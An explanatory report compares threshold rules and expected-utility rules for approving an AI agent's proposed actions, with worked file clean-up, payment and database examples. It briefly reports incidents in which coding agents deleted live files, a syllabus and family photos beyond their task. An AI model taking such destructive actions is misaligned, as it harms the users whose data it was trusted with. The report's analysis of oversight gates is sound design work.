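# Approving an agent's action: two probability thresholds or the expected utility of four outcomes

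## What are the two rules, and what does each need to know?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by deleting a file, sending a message or moving money. For many agents, a person, a second model or a few lines of code checks each proposed action and approves or blocks it. Whether the action will get the task done, and whether it will do harm, are both uncertain, so the decision has to rest on probabilities. There are two common rules for making it. One sets a minimum for the chance of success and a maximum for the chance of harm, and approves any action that meets both. The other assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights the values by their probabilities, and approves the action if the total is at least as good as not acting. Researchers who run early drug trials use both methods too, since they don't know in advance whether a dose will work or whether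 it will poison the patient.

### Four outcomes of one clean-up

Suppose an office team asks an agent to clear old files from a shared drive. Call it a success if the old files are gone at the end, and call it harm if anyone loses a file still in use. That leaves four outcomes, and exactly one of them will occur:

- harmless success: the old files go and everything else stays;
- harmful success: the old files go and a live folder goes with them;
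- harmful failure: a live folder goes and the old files stay;
- harmless failure: the old files stay, and so does everything else that anyone needs.

Both harmful outcomes have happened in practice. In September 2026 a developer's coding agent was cleaning out a test environment and followed pointers in it to the developer's live files. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes, of which some 7,300 needed deleting anyway and 48,218 were live. Judged purely as a clean-up, that was a harmful success. The law professor William Baude got a harmful failure when he asked an agent to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes without updating the page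 numbers.

### The rules in symbols

Write *s* for the probability that the action succeeds and *h* for the probability that it does harm. These are marginal probabilities, meaning that each one counts its own event whatever happens to the other. The threshold rule takes a floor *F* and a ceiling *C* and approves the action if

s ≥ F and h ≤ C.

Some drug trials use a slightly more cautious version of the two-threshold rule. *Joint time-to-event partial order continual reassessment method* describes a group of trial designs for pairs of drugs. Patients may receive a combination only if there is a high enough probability that its toxicity rate is below one target and a high enough probability that its activity rate is above another. The cut-offs apply to the researchers' confidence about the rates, but a combination must still pass two separate tests.

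The expected-utility rule approves the action if

P(harmless success) · u(harmless success) + P(harmful success) · u(harmful success) + P(harmful failure) · u(harmful failure) + P(harmless failure) · u(harmless failure) ≥ u(not acting),

where *u* is the value, or utility, of an outcome. Eric Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), proposed this standard for software agents long before language models. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the calendar, and his principle was that an agent should act on its own only when it expects acting to be worth more to the user than not acting.

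The left-hand side contains four probabilities, while the threshold rule uses two. A single further number closes the gap. Let *q*, the overlap, be the probability that success and harm both occur. Then harmful success has probability *q* by definition. Harmless success takes up the rest of the successes, *s* − *q*, and harmful failure the rest of the harms, *h* − *q*. Harmless failure gets what remains, which is 1 − *s* − *h* + *q*. If the clean-up has *s* = 0.8, *h* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.1, the probabilities are:

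| | Harm | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The threshold rule uses only the totals in the margins, which limit the inner cells but do not determine them. *q* can be no larger than the smaller of *s* and *h*, and no smaller than *s* + *h* − 1 or zero, whichever is greater. Here *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.2. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same limits for two successive steps of an agent's run. It also gives a formula for any two yes-or-no events, in which the joint probability equals the product of the marginals plus a term proportional to the correlation between the events. For the clean-up, this gives *q* = 0.16 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between success and harm. If the two are independent, *q* is 0.16. The table's 0.1 corresponds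 to a correlation of about −0.38, which means harm is more likely when the job fails.

### What the values mean

Suppose the team assigns these utilities, with not acting at zero: +10 for a harmless success, −2 for a harmless failure (someone has to sort out the half-finished run), −20 for a harmful success and −40 for a harmful failure. A lost folder is harder to restore after a failure, since on this drive a finished run leaves a complete log of deletions and an aborted run leaves none. The expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, which is above zero, so the rule permits the action.

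A utility of −40 for harmful failure describes which gambles the team would accept, not a sum of money or a number of hours. If harmless success is +10 and not acting is 0, the team would be indifferent between leaving the drive alone and a gamble with a four-in-five chance of harmless success and a one-in-five chance of harmful failure, because 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. One way to get the utilities is to ask the team for odds like these.

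The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares utility to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same facts and a multiplication and an addition convert one into the other. If the team doubles all its numbers and adds 80, the outcomes become 100 for harmless success, 76 for harmless failure, 40 for harmful success and 0 for harmful failure, with not acting at 80. The expected utility of acting becomes 81.6, which is still higher than that of not acting. The decision depends on how far each outcome lies above or below not acting, relative to the others. Setting not acting to zero makes those distances easy to read.

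*Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* uses a scale from 0 to 100 for drug doses, with 100 for a patient who responds without toxicity and 0 for one who has toxicity without a response. That design picks the best of several admissible doses, so it can compare them with each other. A check on a single proposed action can only compare it with not acting, so not acting needs a score on the same scale.

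"Harmful success covers losing one spreadsheet as well as losing 48,000 files, so its utility has to be an average over those cases, weighted by how likely each is. That average depends heavily on whether the loss is permanent. Baude got his files back from Dropbox. In an alleged case from February 2026, listed in the AI Incident Database, an agent that was supposed to organize a desktop and delete temporary Office files deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photos. Apple support later helped recover them through iCloud. Where such a backup exists, a utility of −40 may be far too pessimistic.

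### What not acting stands for

An agent that declines an action may do nothing, ask the user, or hand the job to a person, and these alternatives have different values. Horvitz let LookOut wait, ask, or go ahead, and observed that asking typically turns out better than an unwanted action and worse than simply doing what the user wanted. He also gave inaction two values, with the lower one for when the user wanted help and missed out on it. A single value for not acting is an average over such cases.

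More recent designs add further options. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, describe a gate for an agent's tool calls that can execute a call directly, verify it first, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, seek human approval, or abstain. The gate chooses the option with the lowest total of remaining risk, computation and interruptions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for actions that rely on an agent's stored memories. It assigns an explicit loss to abstaining and lets an action proceed only if the action's expected loss is no higher than that and it also meets two risk limits. In *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent that does not know whether it has authorization must not execute the action, but it can request permission.

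So the team should compare the action with the best available alternative. If they can have a colleague check the deletion list first, and that is worth 3 more than leaving the drive alone, then it is better than the clean-up, which is worth only 0.8 more. The threshold rule does not include the value of the alternative, so its user would have to notice that a better alternative exists and tighten *F* or *C* by hand.

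### One formula for expected utility

Putting the four probabilities into the expected-utility formula gives

EU = (s − q) · u(harmless success) + q · u(harmful success) + (h − q) · u(harmful failure) + (1 − s − h + q) · u(harmless failure).

Now collect the terms. Those without *s*, *h* or *q* leave u(harmless failure). Those with *s* leave the difference that success makes when there is no harm, and those with *h* leave the difference that harm makes when there is no success. Everything else contains *q*:

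EU = u(harmless failure) + s · [u(harmless success) − u(harmless failure)] − h · [u(harmless failure) − u(harmful failure)] + q · k,

where

k = u(harmful success) + u(harmless failure) − u(harmless success) − u(harmful failure).

For the clean-up this reads −2 + 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 38 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, as before.

The last term, *qk*, is a correction. The *h* term subtracts 38 for every harm, which is the utility lost when harm accompanies a failure. When harm accompanies a success, the loss is only 30 (from +10 to −20), so *qk* adds back the difference of 8 for those cases. The interaction term *k* is positive when harm lowers utility more after a failure than after a success, as here, negative in the opposite case, and zero when the loss is the same either way.

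If *k* is zero, expected utility doesn't depend on the overlap, so the two marginals are enough to compute it. Some dose-finding designs score doses this way. *A Bayesian quasi-likelihood design for identifying the minimum effective dose* subtracts a fixed multiple of the toxicity rate from the efficacy, and describes a separate score for each combination of outcomes as the more general approach. In this report's terms, the multiple is the loss from harm divided by the gain from success.

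### What the user has to supply

The threshold rule requires two estimates, *s* and *h*, and two cut-offs. The expected-utility rule requires three estimates, *s*, *h* and *q*, and the values of four outcomes relative to not acting. Only three of those values are independent, because the unit of value is arbitrary.

The third estimate is often hard to get. *LEASH* (2026), an evaluation of robot agents, sorts each run into harm, safe success or safe incomplete, and counts any run that did damage as harm, whether or not the robot finished its task. Scored that way, the clean-up would show 0.2 harm, 0.7 safe success and 0.1 safe incomplete. With the team's values, its expected utility could then lie anywhere from −1.2, if every harmful run failed, to 2.8, if every harmful run succeeded, so whether the action is worth taking depends on how many of the harmful runs succeeded. Drug-trial statisticians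 have handled this problem in more than one way. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes a design that models efficacy and toxicity separately and then adds a combined model for the four joint outcomes. *Phase I/II Design for Selecting Subgroup‐Specific Optimal Biological Doses for Prespecified Subgroups* assumes that efficacy and toxicity are independent, which gives *q* without a separate estimate, but the result is correct only if the assumption holds.

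Assigning values to the outcomes also takes work. *Estimands for Early‐Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology* notes that efficacy without toxicity should ideally rank highest, but that researchers need experts to say how much efficacy with toxicity is worth, and how much having neither is worth. A user of cut-offs faces the same question. Horvitz let LookOut's users set thresholds directly, and pointed out that such thresholds imply an unwritten expected-utility model. His thresholds applied to one probability, that the user wanted the service, and in that case a cut-off can reproduce the expected-utility decision exactly.

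When the threshold rule uses two probabilities and two cut-offs, it can disagree with the expected-utility rule in either direction. A misapproval is an action that the threshold rule approves although its expected utility is below that of not acting. Suppose the floor for the probability of success is 0.75 and the ceiling for the probability of harm is 0.25, so the clean-up passes. If the live folder is more valuable than the team assumed, so that both harmful outcomes are worth 10 less, the expected utility falls to −1.2. The threshold rule still approves the clean-up because the probabilities haven't changed. A misrejection is an action that the threshold rule rejects although its expected utility is above that of not acting. For example, a clean-up with a 0.6 chance of success and no chance of harm has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, but it fails the floor.

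Both words take expected utility as the standard of a good decision. Expected utility theory is the prevailing view, but it is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion and imprecise probabilities among the major challenges to it, and Martin Smith objects in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that it cannot set aside even the most far-fetched risk.

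## Why do the rules disagree even when harm costs the same in success and in failure?

The expected-utility rule uses the overlap between success and harm and the threshold rule doesn't, which explains some of their disagreements. But the rules also disagree when harm lowers utility by the same amount whether or not the task succeeds (*k* = 0), in which case both use only *s* and *h*. Utility is then the sum of one part for success and one for harm. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, a paper in operations research, describes this additive form as commonly used and shows that it is a special case of a more general family.

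### A rectangle and a sloping line

Say that harmless success is worth 1, harmless failure is worth 0 (the same as not acting), and any harm subtracts 9. Harmful success is then worth −8 and harmful failure −9, so the expected utility of acting is

EU = s − 9h.

In a square with *s* running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and *h* from 0 to 1 up the side, a threshold rule with a floor of 0.8 on *s* and a ceiling of 0.1 on *h* approves a rectangle in the bottom right-hand corner, 0.2 wide and 0.1 high. The expected-utility rule approves everything on or below the line *h* = *s*/9. This region is a long thin wedge that widens from a point at the bottom left corner to a height of 1/9 at the right-hand edge. Most of the rectangle lies inside the wedge, but its top left corner does not, and most of the wedge lies outside the rectangle.

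Take three actions, each written as (*s*, *h*):

- (0.8, 0.1) just passes both tests, but its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so it is a misapproval.
- (0.75, 0.01) fails the floor, but its expected utility is 0.75 − 0.09 = +0.66, so it is a misrejection.
- (0.95, 0.05) passes, and its expected utility is 0.95 − 0.45 = +0.5, so the rules agree.

The slope of the line means that one extra percentage point in the probability of harm is acceptable if the probability of success rises by nine points. The rectangle allows no such trade-off, so an action whose probability of success is five points below the floor fails even if it is almost perfectly safe.

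No choice of *F* and *C* can make the two regions match if each cut-off rules out some actions. If expected utility is negative at the rectangle's corner, (*F*, *C*), the threshold rule approves an action there that it shouldn't. If it is zero or positive, moving straight down to *h* = 0 raises it above zero by removing the risk of harm. A point slightly to the left, still at *h* = 0, also has positive expected utility, but the threshold rule rejects it. The argument works for any sloping line.

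The team can still choose which errors to make. To rule out misapprovals in this example, it needs *C* ≤ *F*/9, which puts the corner on or below the line. The largest rectangle that meets this condition has a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1/18, and it covers half of the wedge. If proposals were spread evenly over the square, a threshold rule with no misapprovals would therefore reject at least half of the worthwhile ones. Real proposals aren't spread evenly. The rules would rarely disagree about an agent whose actions cluster around (0.99, 0.001), but they would disagree often if the agent frequently proposed actions that were unlikely to succeed and very unlikely to do harm.

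### Barely passing

The threshold rule wrongly approves the action at (0.8, 0.1) because it accepts together two risks that are each acceptable alone. An 80% chance of success with no chance of harm is worth +0.8, and certain success with a 10% chance of harm is worth +0.1. An 80% chance of success with a 10% chance of harm is worth −0.1. The team may have picked each cut-off sensibly, by asking how much of one problem it could tolerate if the other were absent, but the rule also approves actions that reach both limits at once.

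In this example, these misapprovals are minor. They all lie in a small triangle at the rectangle's top left corner, about 3% of its area, and none loses more than 0.1. The misrejections are worse, since the rule turns away safe actions worth up to almost 0.8. So with these numbers, the threshold rule errs mostly by being too strict.

### Rare harm, high stakes

That changes when the stakes go up. Let harm subtract 99 instead of 9, and leave the floor and the ceiling alone:

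| Action (*s*, *h*) | Threshold rule | EU if harm subtracts 9 | EU if harm subtracts 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | approves | −0.1 | −9.1 |
| (0.75, 0.01) | rejects | +0.66 | −0.24 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | approves | +0.5 | −4.0 |
| (0.95, 0.01) | approves | +0.86 | −0.04 |

The action (0.95, 0.05), which was a good one before, now loses 4.0 on average. It still passes both thresholds comfortably, with half the permitted chance of harm and a success rate well above the floor. Even if its chance of harm were cut to a tenth of the ceiling, it would be slightly worse than doing nothing. The line has dropped to *h* = *s*/99, and about 91% of the rectangle lies above it.

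A misapproval can therefore happen in two ways. The action can be too close to both cut-offs, or its harm can be rare but far too severe for a ceiling that the team chose with smaller harms in mind. The threshold rule accounts for the size of the harm only through *C*, so a team that sets *C* once and later gives its agent access to the payroll starts accepting much worse risks without noticing.

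Some agent gates account for the size of the harm directly. The gate in *CASEL* separately estimates the probability that a tool call is wrong and the severity of the consequence, on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two. A call with a 5% chance of being wrong and a severity of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.045. A call with a 20% chance and a severity of 0.1 has an expected loss of only 0.02, but a ceiling on probability alone would block this second call more readily.

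### When one threshold is exact

A single threshold can match the expected-utility rule when success is certain. In the first example, the expected utility is then 1 − 9*h*, which is at least zero exactly when *h* ≤ 1/9, so a ceiling of 1/9 on *h* gives the same decisions. This case is the right-hand edge of the square. The sloping line crosses that edge at one point, so one number is enough to separate the actions to approve from those to reject.

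Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the cut-off for any decision with two options and two possible states of the world. Let *G* be what approving gains over declining if there is no harm, and *L* what it loses if there is. Then the highest acceptable probability of harm is

G / (G + L).

In the example, *G* = 1 and *L* = 8, which gives 1/9 again. *Two dimension threshold model for medical decision making* describes a medical version of this idea, from Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor estimates the probability that the patient has a disease and compares it with a threshold fixed in advance. If the benefit of treating a sick patient is nine times the harm of treating a healthy one, the doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

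To get the right cut-off, the team has to measure both options from the same starting point. Elkan warns that it is easy to make mistakes with opportunity costs here. If the team scores a success at +1 and also scores declining at −1 because it misses the success, it counts the success twice. When success is certain, the ceiling on the probability of harm is then 2/9, double what it should be.

The best-known result of this kind is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It applies to a program that recognises patterns, such as handwritten letters, and may decline to answer. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and λ for declining, where λ is below one half. The best policy is to answer when the most likely label has a probability of at least 1 − λ and to decline otherwise. If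 the penalty for declining is 0.2, the program should answer when that probability is at least 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, it makes no difference whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule supports putting a floor under an agent's chance of success only in the special case where failure and harm are the same event. In Chow's problem a wrong answer is both, so *h* = 1 − *s* and every possible action lies on the diagonal of the square. The sloping line crosses the diagonal once, so a floor on *s* alone is exact. In the running example the condition becomes *s* − 9(1 − *s*) ≥ 0, or *s* ≥ 0.9, which is Chow's rule with λ = 0.1. If an agent can fail harmlessly or succeed harmfully, its actions can lie off the diagonal, and the single floor is no longer exact.

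The theory also doesn't say to add a second cut-off at that point. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states Chow's model for any table of losses, so different errors can have different losses. The optimal policy is to accept a prediction when its expected loss is below the loss from rejecting it, which is the expected-utility rule with the signs reversed.

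If the cost of rejecting is too hard to pin down, it may be easier to fix a tolerable level of risk. Franc and colleagues cover this case too. To accept as many predictions as possible while keeping the average loss on the accepted ones below a target, the best policy is still a single cut-off on expected loss, apart from some randomising at the boundary. The same holds for agents, as an example without utilities shows. Suppose a team will tolerate 0.1 expected harms in total and wants as many successes as possible. It can use the whole allowance on one action at (0.8, 0.1), for 0.8 expected successes, or approve ten actions at (0.75, 0.01), for 7.5. The threshold rule approves the first action and rejects the other ten.

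### What Chow's rule takes for granted

The simple form of the rule makes every error equally bad. That is a reasonable way to treat misread letters and a poor way to treat what agents do. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, presents a gate for robots that take instructions through a language model, and it shows what happens when errors differ. The gate sorts an instruction into clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then executes it, asks a question or refuses. Executing an unsafe instruction costs 20, an ambiguous one 5 and an infeasible one 3. With Derner's costs for asking and refusing, the gate should execute only if

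P(clear) > 5 · P(ambiguous) + 2 · P(infeasible) + 18 · P(unsafe).

If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the formula reduces to one exact threshold, and the robot should execute when P(clear) is above 18/19, or about 95%. With all four conditions possible, no single threshold on P(clear) gives the right decision in every case. An instruction that is 80% likely to be clear and 20% likely to be infeasible satisfies the formula, since 0.8 is more than 0.4, but the robot should ask first about one that is 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be unsafe, since 0.94 is less than 1.08. The boundary also depends on the size of the penalties. If the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction is 100 instead of 20, the weight of 18 becomes 98 and the two-condition threshold rises to 98/99.

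Chow's rule also needs the right probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when they are known exactly, which they never are in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown as well. The objection is fair, but it applies to both rules discussed here. An agent that reports a 5% chance of harm when the true chance is 15% will also get past a ceiling of 0.1.

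The assumption that fits agents worst is probably that declining has a fixed cost. If the cost varies from case to case in a known way, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a simple fix, which is to set the cut-off at 1 minus the cost of rejecting that case. With agents, though, the cost of stopping may have little to do with the risk. As Lin and colleagues point out, two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a simple question would save one and nothing would save the other. A cut-off on risk is then optimal only if the benefit of stepping in rises with the risk.

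Some evidence suggests that this condition fails. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interventions in which a second model corrects an agent partway through its task. The corrections made results worse, sometimes disastrously, where the agents mostly succeeded, and improved them by about 1 to 3 percentage points where the agents mostly failed. The outcome depended less on how well the second model predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to being corrected. Blocking a single action beforehand may disrupt an agent less than correcting it mid-task, but the result suggests that a team should measure the loss from declining an action before deriving a threshold from it.

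### Separate cut-offs for separate kinds of action

A defender of the threshold rule can reasonably answer the example in which harm subtracts 99 by setting separate cut-offs for each class of action. Nobody should use the same ceiling for deleting a temporary file and for wiring money.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose sorting an agent's tools into low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk classes, according to whether the effects are reversible, whether outsiders can see them and whether anything of value changes hands. Searching and reading are low risk, moving a file is medium risk, and sending email, deleting and transferring funds are high risk. A borderline tool goes into the higher class. Their system hides medium-risk and high-risk tools until the agent has the required authorization. It does not use a pair of probability cut-offs, but a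 team could attach a probability ceiling to each class.

This repairs much of the problem with high stakes. In a class where harm subtracts 9, a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.8/9 (about 0.089) rule out every misapproval. Where harm subtracts 99, the ceiling has to be about 0.008, so the rule correctly rejects the action at (0.95, 0.05). The team can also vary the floor. For tools that only read, where harm is close to impossible and a failed attempt subtracts nothing, it could drop the floor and so avoid most of the misrejections.

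But harms also differ within a class. Say that nine in ten deletions would subtract 9 if they went wrong and one in ten would subtract 99. The average is 18, which suggests a ceiling of 0.8/18, or about 0.044. A deletion at (0.95, 0.04) passes, but if it is one that would subtract 99, its expected utility is about −3. The rule also rejects a deletion at (0.95, 0.08) that would subtract only 9, although its expected utility is +0.23. Smaller classes help, up to a point. In Elkan's example of a bank that approves or refuses card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs its full amount, approving a genuine one earns 2% of it, and refusing gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was genuine. The highest acceptable probability of fraud is then about 15% for a $100 payment, 4% for $1,000 and 2% for $10,000. Because the ceiling changes with the amount, a bank that wanted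 exact cut-offs would need a class for each amount.

Iyer and Babu name another limitation of classes: a label on each tool cannot express that a tool harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with others. One can also classify the harms instead of the actions. *Proactive Service Agents* keeps expected utility as the measure of an action and adds a limit on the probability that the loss exceeds some unacceptable level. Such a limit distinguishes a lost spreadsheet from a lost archive. Lin and colleagues note, however, that coarse classes may still limit the worst harm when estimates for individual actions are inaccurate.

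Giving each class its own ceiling does not by itself stop the rule from approving actions that barely pass but have negative expected utility. Suppose the team sets each ceiling at the value that would be exact if success were certain, which is 1/9 in one class and 1/99 in the other. An action exactly at the ceiling and at the floor of 0.8 then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 in both classes, and in any other class whose ceiling is set this way. Lowering each ceiling to 0.8 times that value prevents these wrong approvals, but the rule still rejects (0.75, 0.001), which is worth +0.65 even when harm subtracts 99. Removing all the disagreements requires a ceiling that depends on the action's own chance of success, *s*/9 or *s*/99, which amounts to using the expected-utility rule.

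### Passing both tests doesn't make an action the best one

Suppose an agent can do the same job in three ways, with chances of success and harm of (0.95, 0.05), (0.85, 0.01) and (0.75, 0.01), and harm subtracts 9. Their expected utilities are 0.5, 0.76 and 0.66. With a floor of 0.8 on success and a ceiling of 0.1 on harm, the threshold rule approves the first two but cannot rank them. It rejects the third, although the third has a higher expected utility than the first. Choosing the approved action with the highest chance of success would select the worst of the three. Choosing the one with the lowest chance of harm works here but would fail in other cases, such as by selecting (0.8, 0), with an expected utility of 0.8, over (0.99, 0.005), with 0.945.

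Expected utility can rank the alternatives if the gate receives them all together rather than one at a time. Iyer and Babu's system makes this kind of comparison by scoring whole sequences of tool calls on their length plus a penalty for risk. At the default setting, one high-risk call carries the same penalty as eight extra steps, so the system will choose a considerably longer sequence to avoid a deletion.

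## When do the same two probabilities call for opposite decisions?

One action can be worth taking and another worse than doing nothing, even though both have the same chance of success *s* and the same chance of harm *h*. This can happen only when the interaction term *k* is not zero, because otherwise the overlap *q* does not matter. The threshold rule treats the two actions alike, as does any other rule that uses only *s* and *h*.

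### What the interaction term measures

Imagine that a coin toss decides whether a task succeeds, and that the user must accept the harm on exactly one side of the coin. Putting the harm with the success gives a 50-50 gamble between harmful success and harmless failure. Putting it with the failure gives a 50-50 gamble between harmless success and harmful failure. The difference in expected utility between these gambles is

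½ · [u(harmful success) + u(harmless failure)] − ½ · [u(harmless success) + u(harmful failure)] = k/2.

So *k* is positive for a user who would rather have the harm when the task succeeds, negative for one who would rather have it when the task fails, and zero for one who doesn't mind. With the office team's utilities for the clean-up, the gamble with the harm when the task succeeds is worth (−20 − 2)/2 = −11, and the gamble with the harm when it fails is worth (10 − 40)/2 = −15. The difference is 4, which is half the clean-up's *k* value of 8.

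Both gambles have a one-half chance of success and a one-half chance of harm, so anyone who prefers one of them must care about something besides those two chances. A user who is indifferent between them has *k* = 0. So when success and harm are both binary, the marginal probabilities are enough to decide exactly when *k* = 0.

This is a small case of a classic result in multiattribute utility theory, the study of choices whose outcomes vary in several respects at once. *Independence, Trade-Offs, and Transformations in Bivariate Utility Functions* (Fishburn, 1965) defines independence between two attributes as indifference between 50-50 gambles. It shows that when independence holds, utility is a function of one attribute plus a function of the other. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* gives the same result for any number of attributes. It also notes that most procedures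 for rating people and products rely on this kind of independence, often implicitly. A gate that scores an action's usefulness and risk separately and adds the scores relies on it too.

Because success and harm have only two levels each, the coin-toss question is enough to check for independence. If they came in many degrees, the check would take many questions. For such cases, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, suggest choosing three or four levels of each attribute and comparing the gambles for every combination.

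### Always preferring success and always disliking harm isn't enough

The marginal probabilities of success and harm may not be enough to make the decision, even for a user who prefers success to failure whether or not there is harm, and prefers no harm to harm whether or not the task succeeds. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) shows this with an example. A person values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy but not wealthy at 2, wealthy but not healthy at 1, and neither at 0, so they always prefer health and always prefer wealth. If all four combinations are equally likely, expected utility is 2. If the person has a one-half chance of both and a one-half chance of neither, expected utility is 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are still one half each.

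The same arithmetic as for *k* explains the difference. The interaction here is 5 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 2. The chance of having both rises by 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.5, and 0.25 × 2 gives the extra 0.5.

Bacchus and Grove call health *utility independent* of wealth if a person's preferences among gambles on health are the same at every level of wealth. They call health and wealth *additively independent* if the person is indifferent between any two gambles with the same marginals. Only additive independence lets a user ignore the overlap. *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (2013) describes utility independence as qualitative and additive independence as arithmetic. For two yes-or-no attributes, a team can check utility independence by ranking the outcomes, but to check additive independence it needs to know how large the differences in utility are.

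The decision theorists Keeney and Raiffa use a different constant for the interaction, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales explain. It is positive when the two attributes are complements, meaning that both together are worth more than the sum of each alone, and negative when they are substitutes. In the clean-up, the attributes are finishing the run and sparing the live files. Starting from a harmful failure, finishing the run adds 20 and sparing the files adds 38, but doing both adds only 50, which is 8 less than the sum. This shortfall is *k*. The two attributes are therefore substitutes, and Keeney and Raiffa's constant has the opposite sign to *k*.

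### Getting rid of the interaction

A team can sometimes change the task so that *k* becomes zero. In the clean-up example, *k* is nonzero only because an aborted run leaves no log. If the agent instead records each deletion on a separate server as it goes, losing a folder lowers utility by 30 whether the run succeeds or fails. The utility of harmful failure then rises from −40 to −32, and *k* is zero. With *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.2, the clean-up is now worth 1.6 at any overlap, whereas before the change it was worth between 0 and 1.6, depending on the overlap.

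In Bacchus and Grove's terms, success and harm are *conditionally* additively independent given the log. The loss from harm is 30 with a log and 38 without one, whether or not the run finishes. The utility is therefore the sum of two parts, one that depends on success and the log and one that depends on harm and the log. The team still has to know how often harm occurs without a log, but not how often harm and success occur together. Bacchus and Grove argue that this weaker condition is useful because attributes that interact in general often stop interacting once something else is fixed.

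*Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) credits Fishburn with the general form of the condition, which divides the attributes into groups that may overlap. The user must be indifferent between any two gambles that give every group the same marginal distribution. For an agent with a dozen relevant attributes, this can greatly reduce the number of questions, though someone still has to identify the right groups.

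Many interactions are inherent in the task and can't be removed this way. For example, logging can't change the fact that sending money to the wrong person is worse if the money arrives.

### How much the overlap can vary

The limits on *q* from the clean-up example have a name, the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935:

max(0, s + h − 1) ≤ q ≤ min(s, h).

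The upper limit holds because the overlap is part of both the successes and the harms, so it can't be larger than either. The lower limit holds because the probability of success or harm or both, *s* + *h* − *q*, can't exceed 1, so *q* must be at least *s* + *h* − 1. Both limits can be reached. At *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.2, an overlap of 0 means that harm occurs exactly when the task fails, and an overlap of 0.2 means that harm occurs only when the task succeeds.

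The distance between the limits equals the smallest of *s*, 1 − *s*, *h* and 1 − *h*. The overlap can change expected utility by at most this distance times the size of *k*. For an action with a 95% chance of success and a 1% chance of harm, the distance is 0.01, so even with a *k* of 8 the overlap can change expected utility by at most 0.08. If that action has an expected utility of 0.3 at any one possible overlap, it has at least 0.22 at all the others, so the team doesn't need to estimate *q*.

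The distance is zero when success is certain, because any harm must then occur alongside success. It is largest, at 0.5, when success and harm each have a probability of one half.

If a team assumes that success and harm are independent, the 95%-and-1% example gives *q* = 0.0095, almost at the upper limit of 0.01. So for agents that usually succeed and rarely do harm, assuming independence is nearly the same as assuming that harm comes only with success. That is cautious if *k* is negative, but close to the most optimistic assumption possible if *k* is positive, in which case the team may badly overrate an action.

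### A payment and a database move

Two jobs have the same probabilities, *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.2. The threshold rule approves both because *s* is above the floor of 0.75 and *h* is below the ceiling of 0.25.

**Case A is a payment.** An agent pays a supplier's invoice and emails the payee a notice with the details of the contract. The team counts the job as a success if the bank confirms the transfer, and as harm if the agent has picked the wrong payee. After a failed transfer, the stranger has only the confidential email, which the team values at −1. After a successful one the stranger has the money too, and the value is −4. Paying the right supplier is worth 1. A failed transfer to the right supplier is worth 0, the same as not acting, because someone can try again. This makes *k* = −4 + 0 − 1 + 1 = −4, and

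EU = 0.8 − 0.2 − 4q = 0.6 − 4q.

**Case B is a database move.** An agent copies a customer database to a new server. The job succeeds if the new copy is complete and works, and the harm is the loss of the old copy. Losing the old copy after a successful move leaves the company without a fallback, so the value drops from 1 to 0.5. Losing it after a failed move leaves no working copy at all, and the value is −5. A failed move that leaves the old copy in place is worth 0. Here *k* = 0.5 + 0 − 1 + 5 = 4.5, and

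EU = 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 + 4.5q = −0.2 + 4.5q.

| Overlap (*q*) | Harmless success | Harmful success | Harmful failure | Harmless failure | EU of payment | EU of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.16 (independence) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.04 | +0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.2 | +0.7 |

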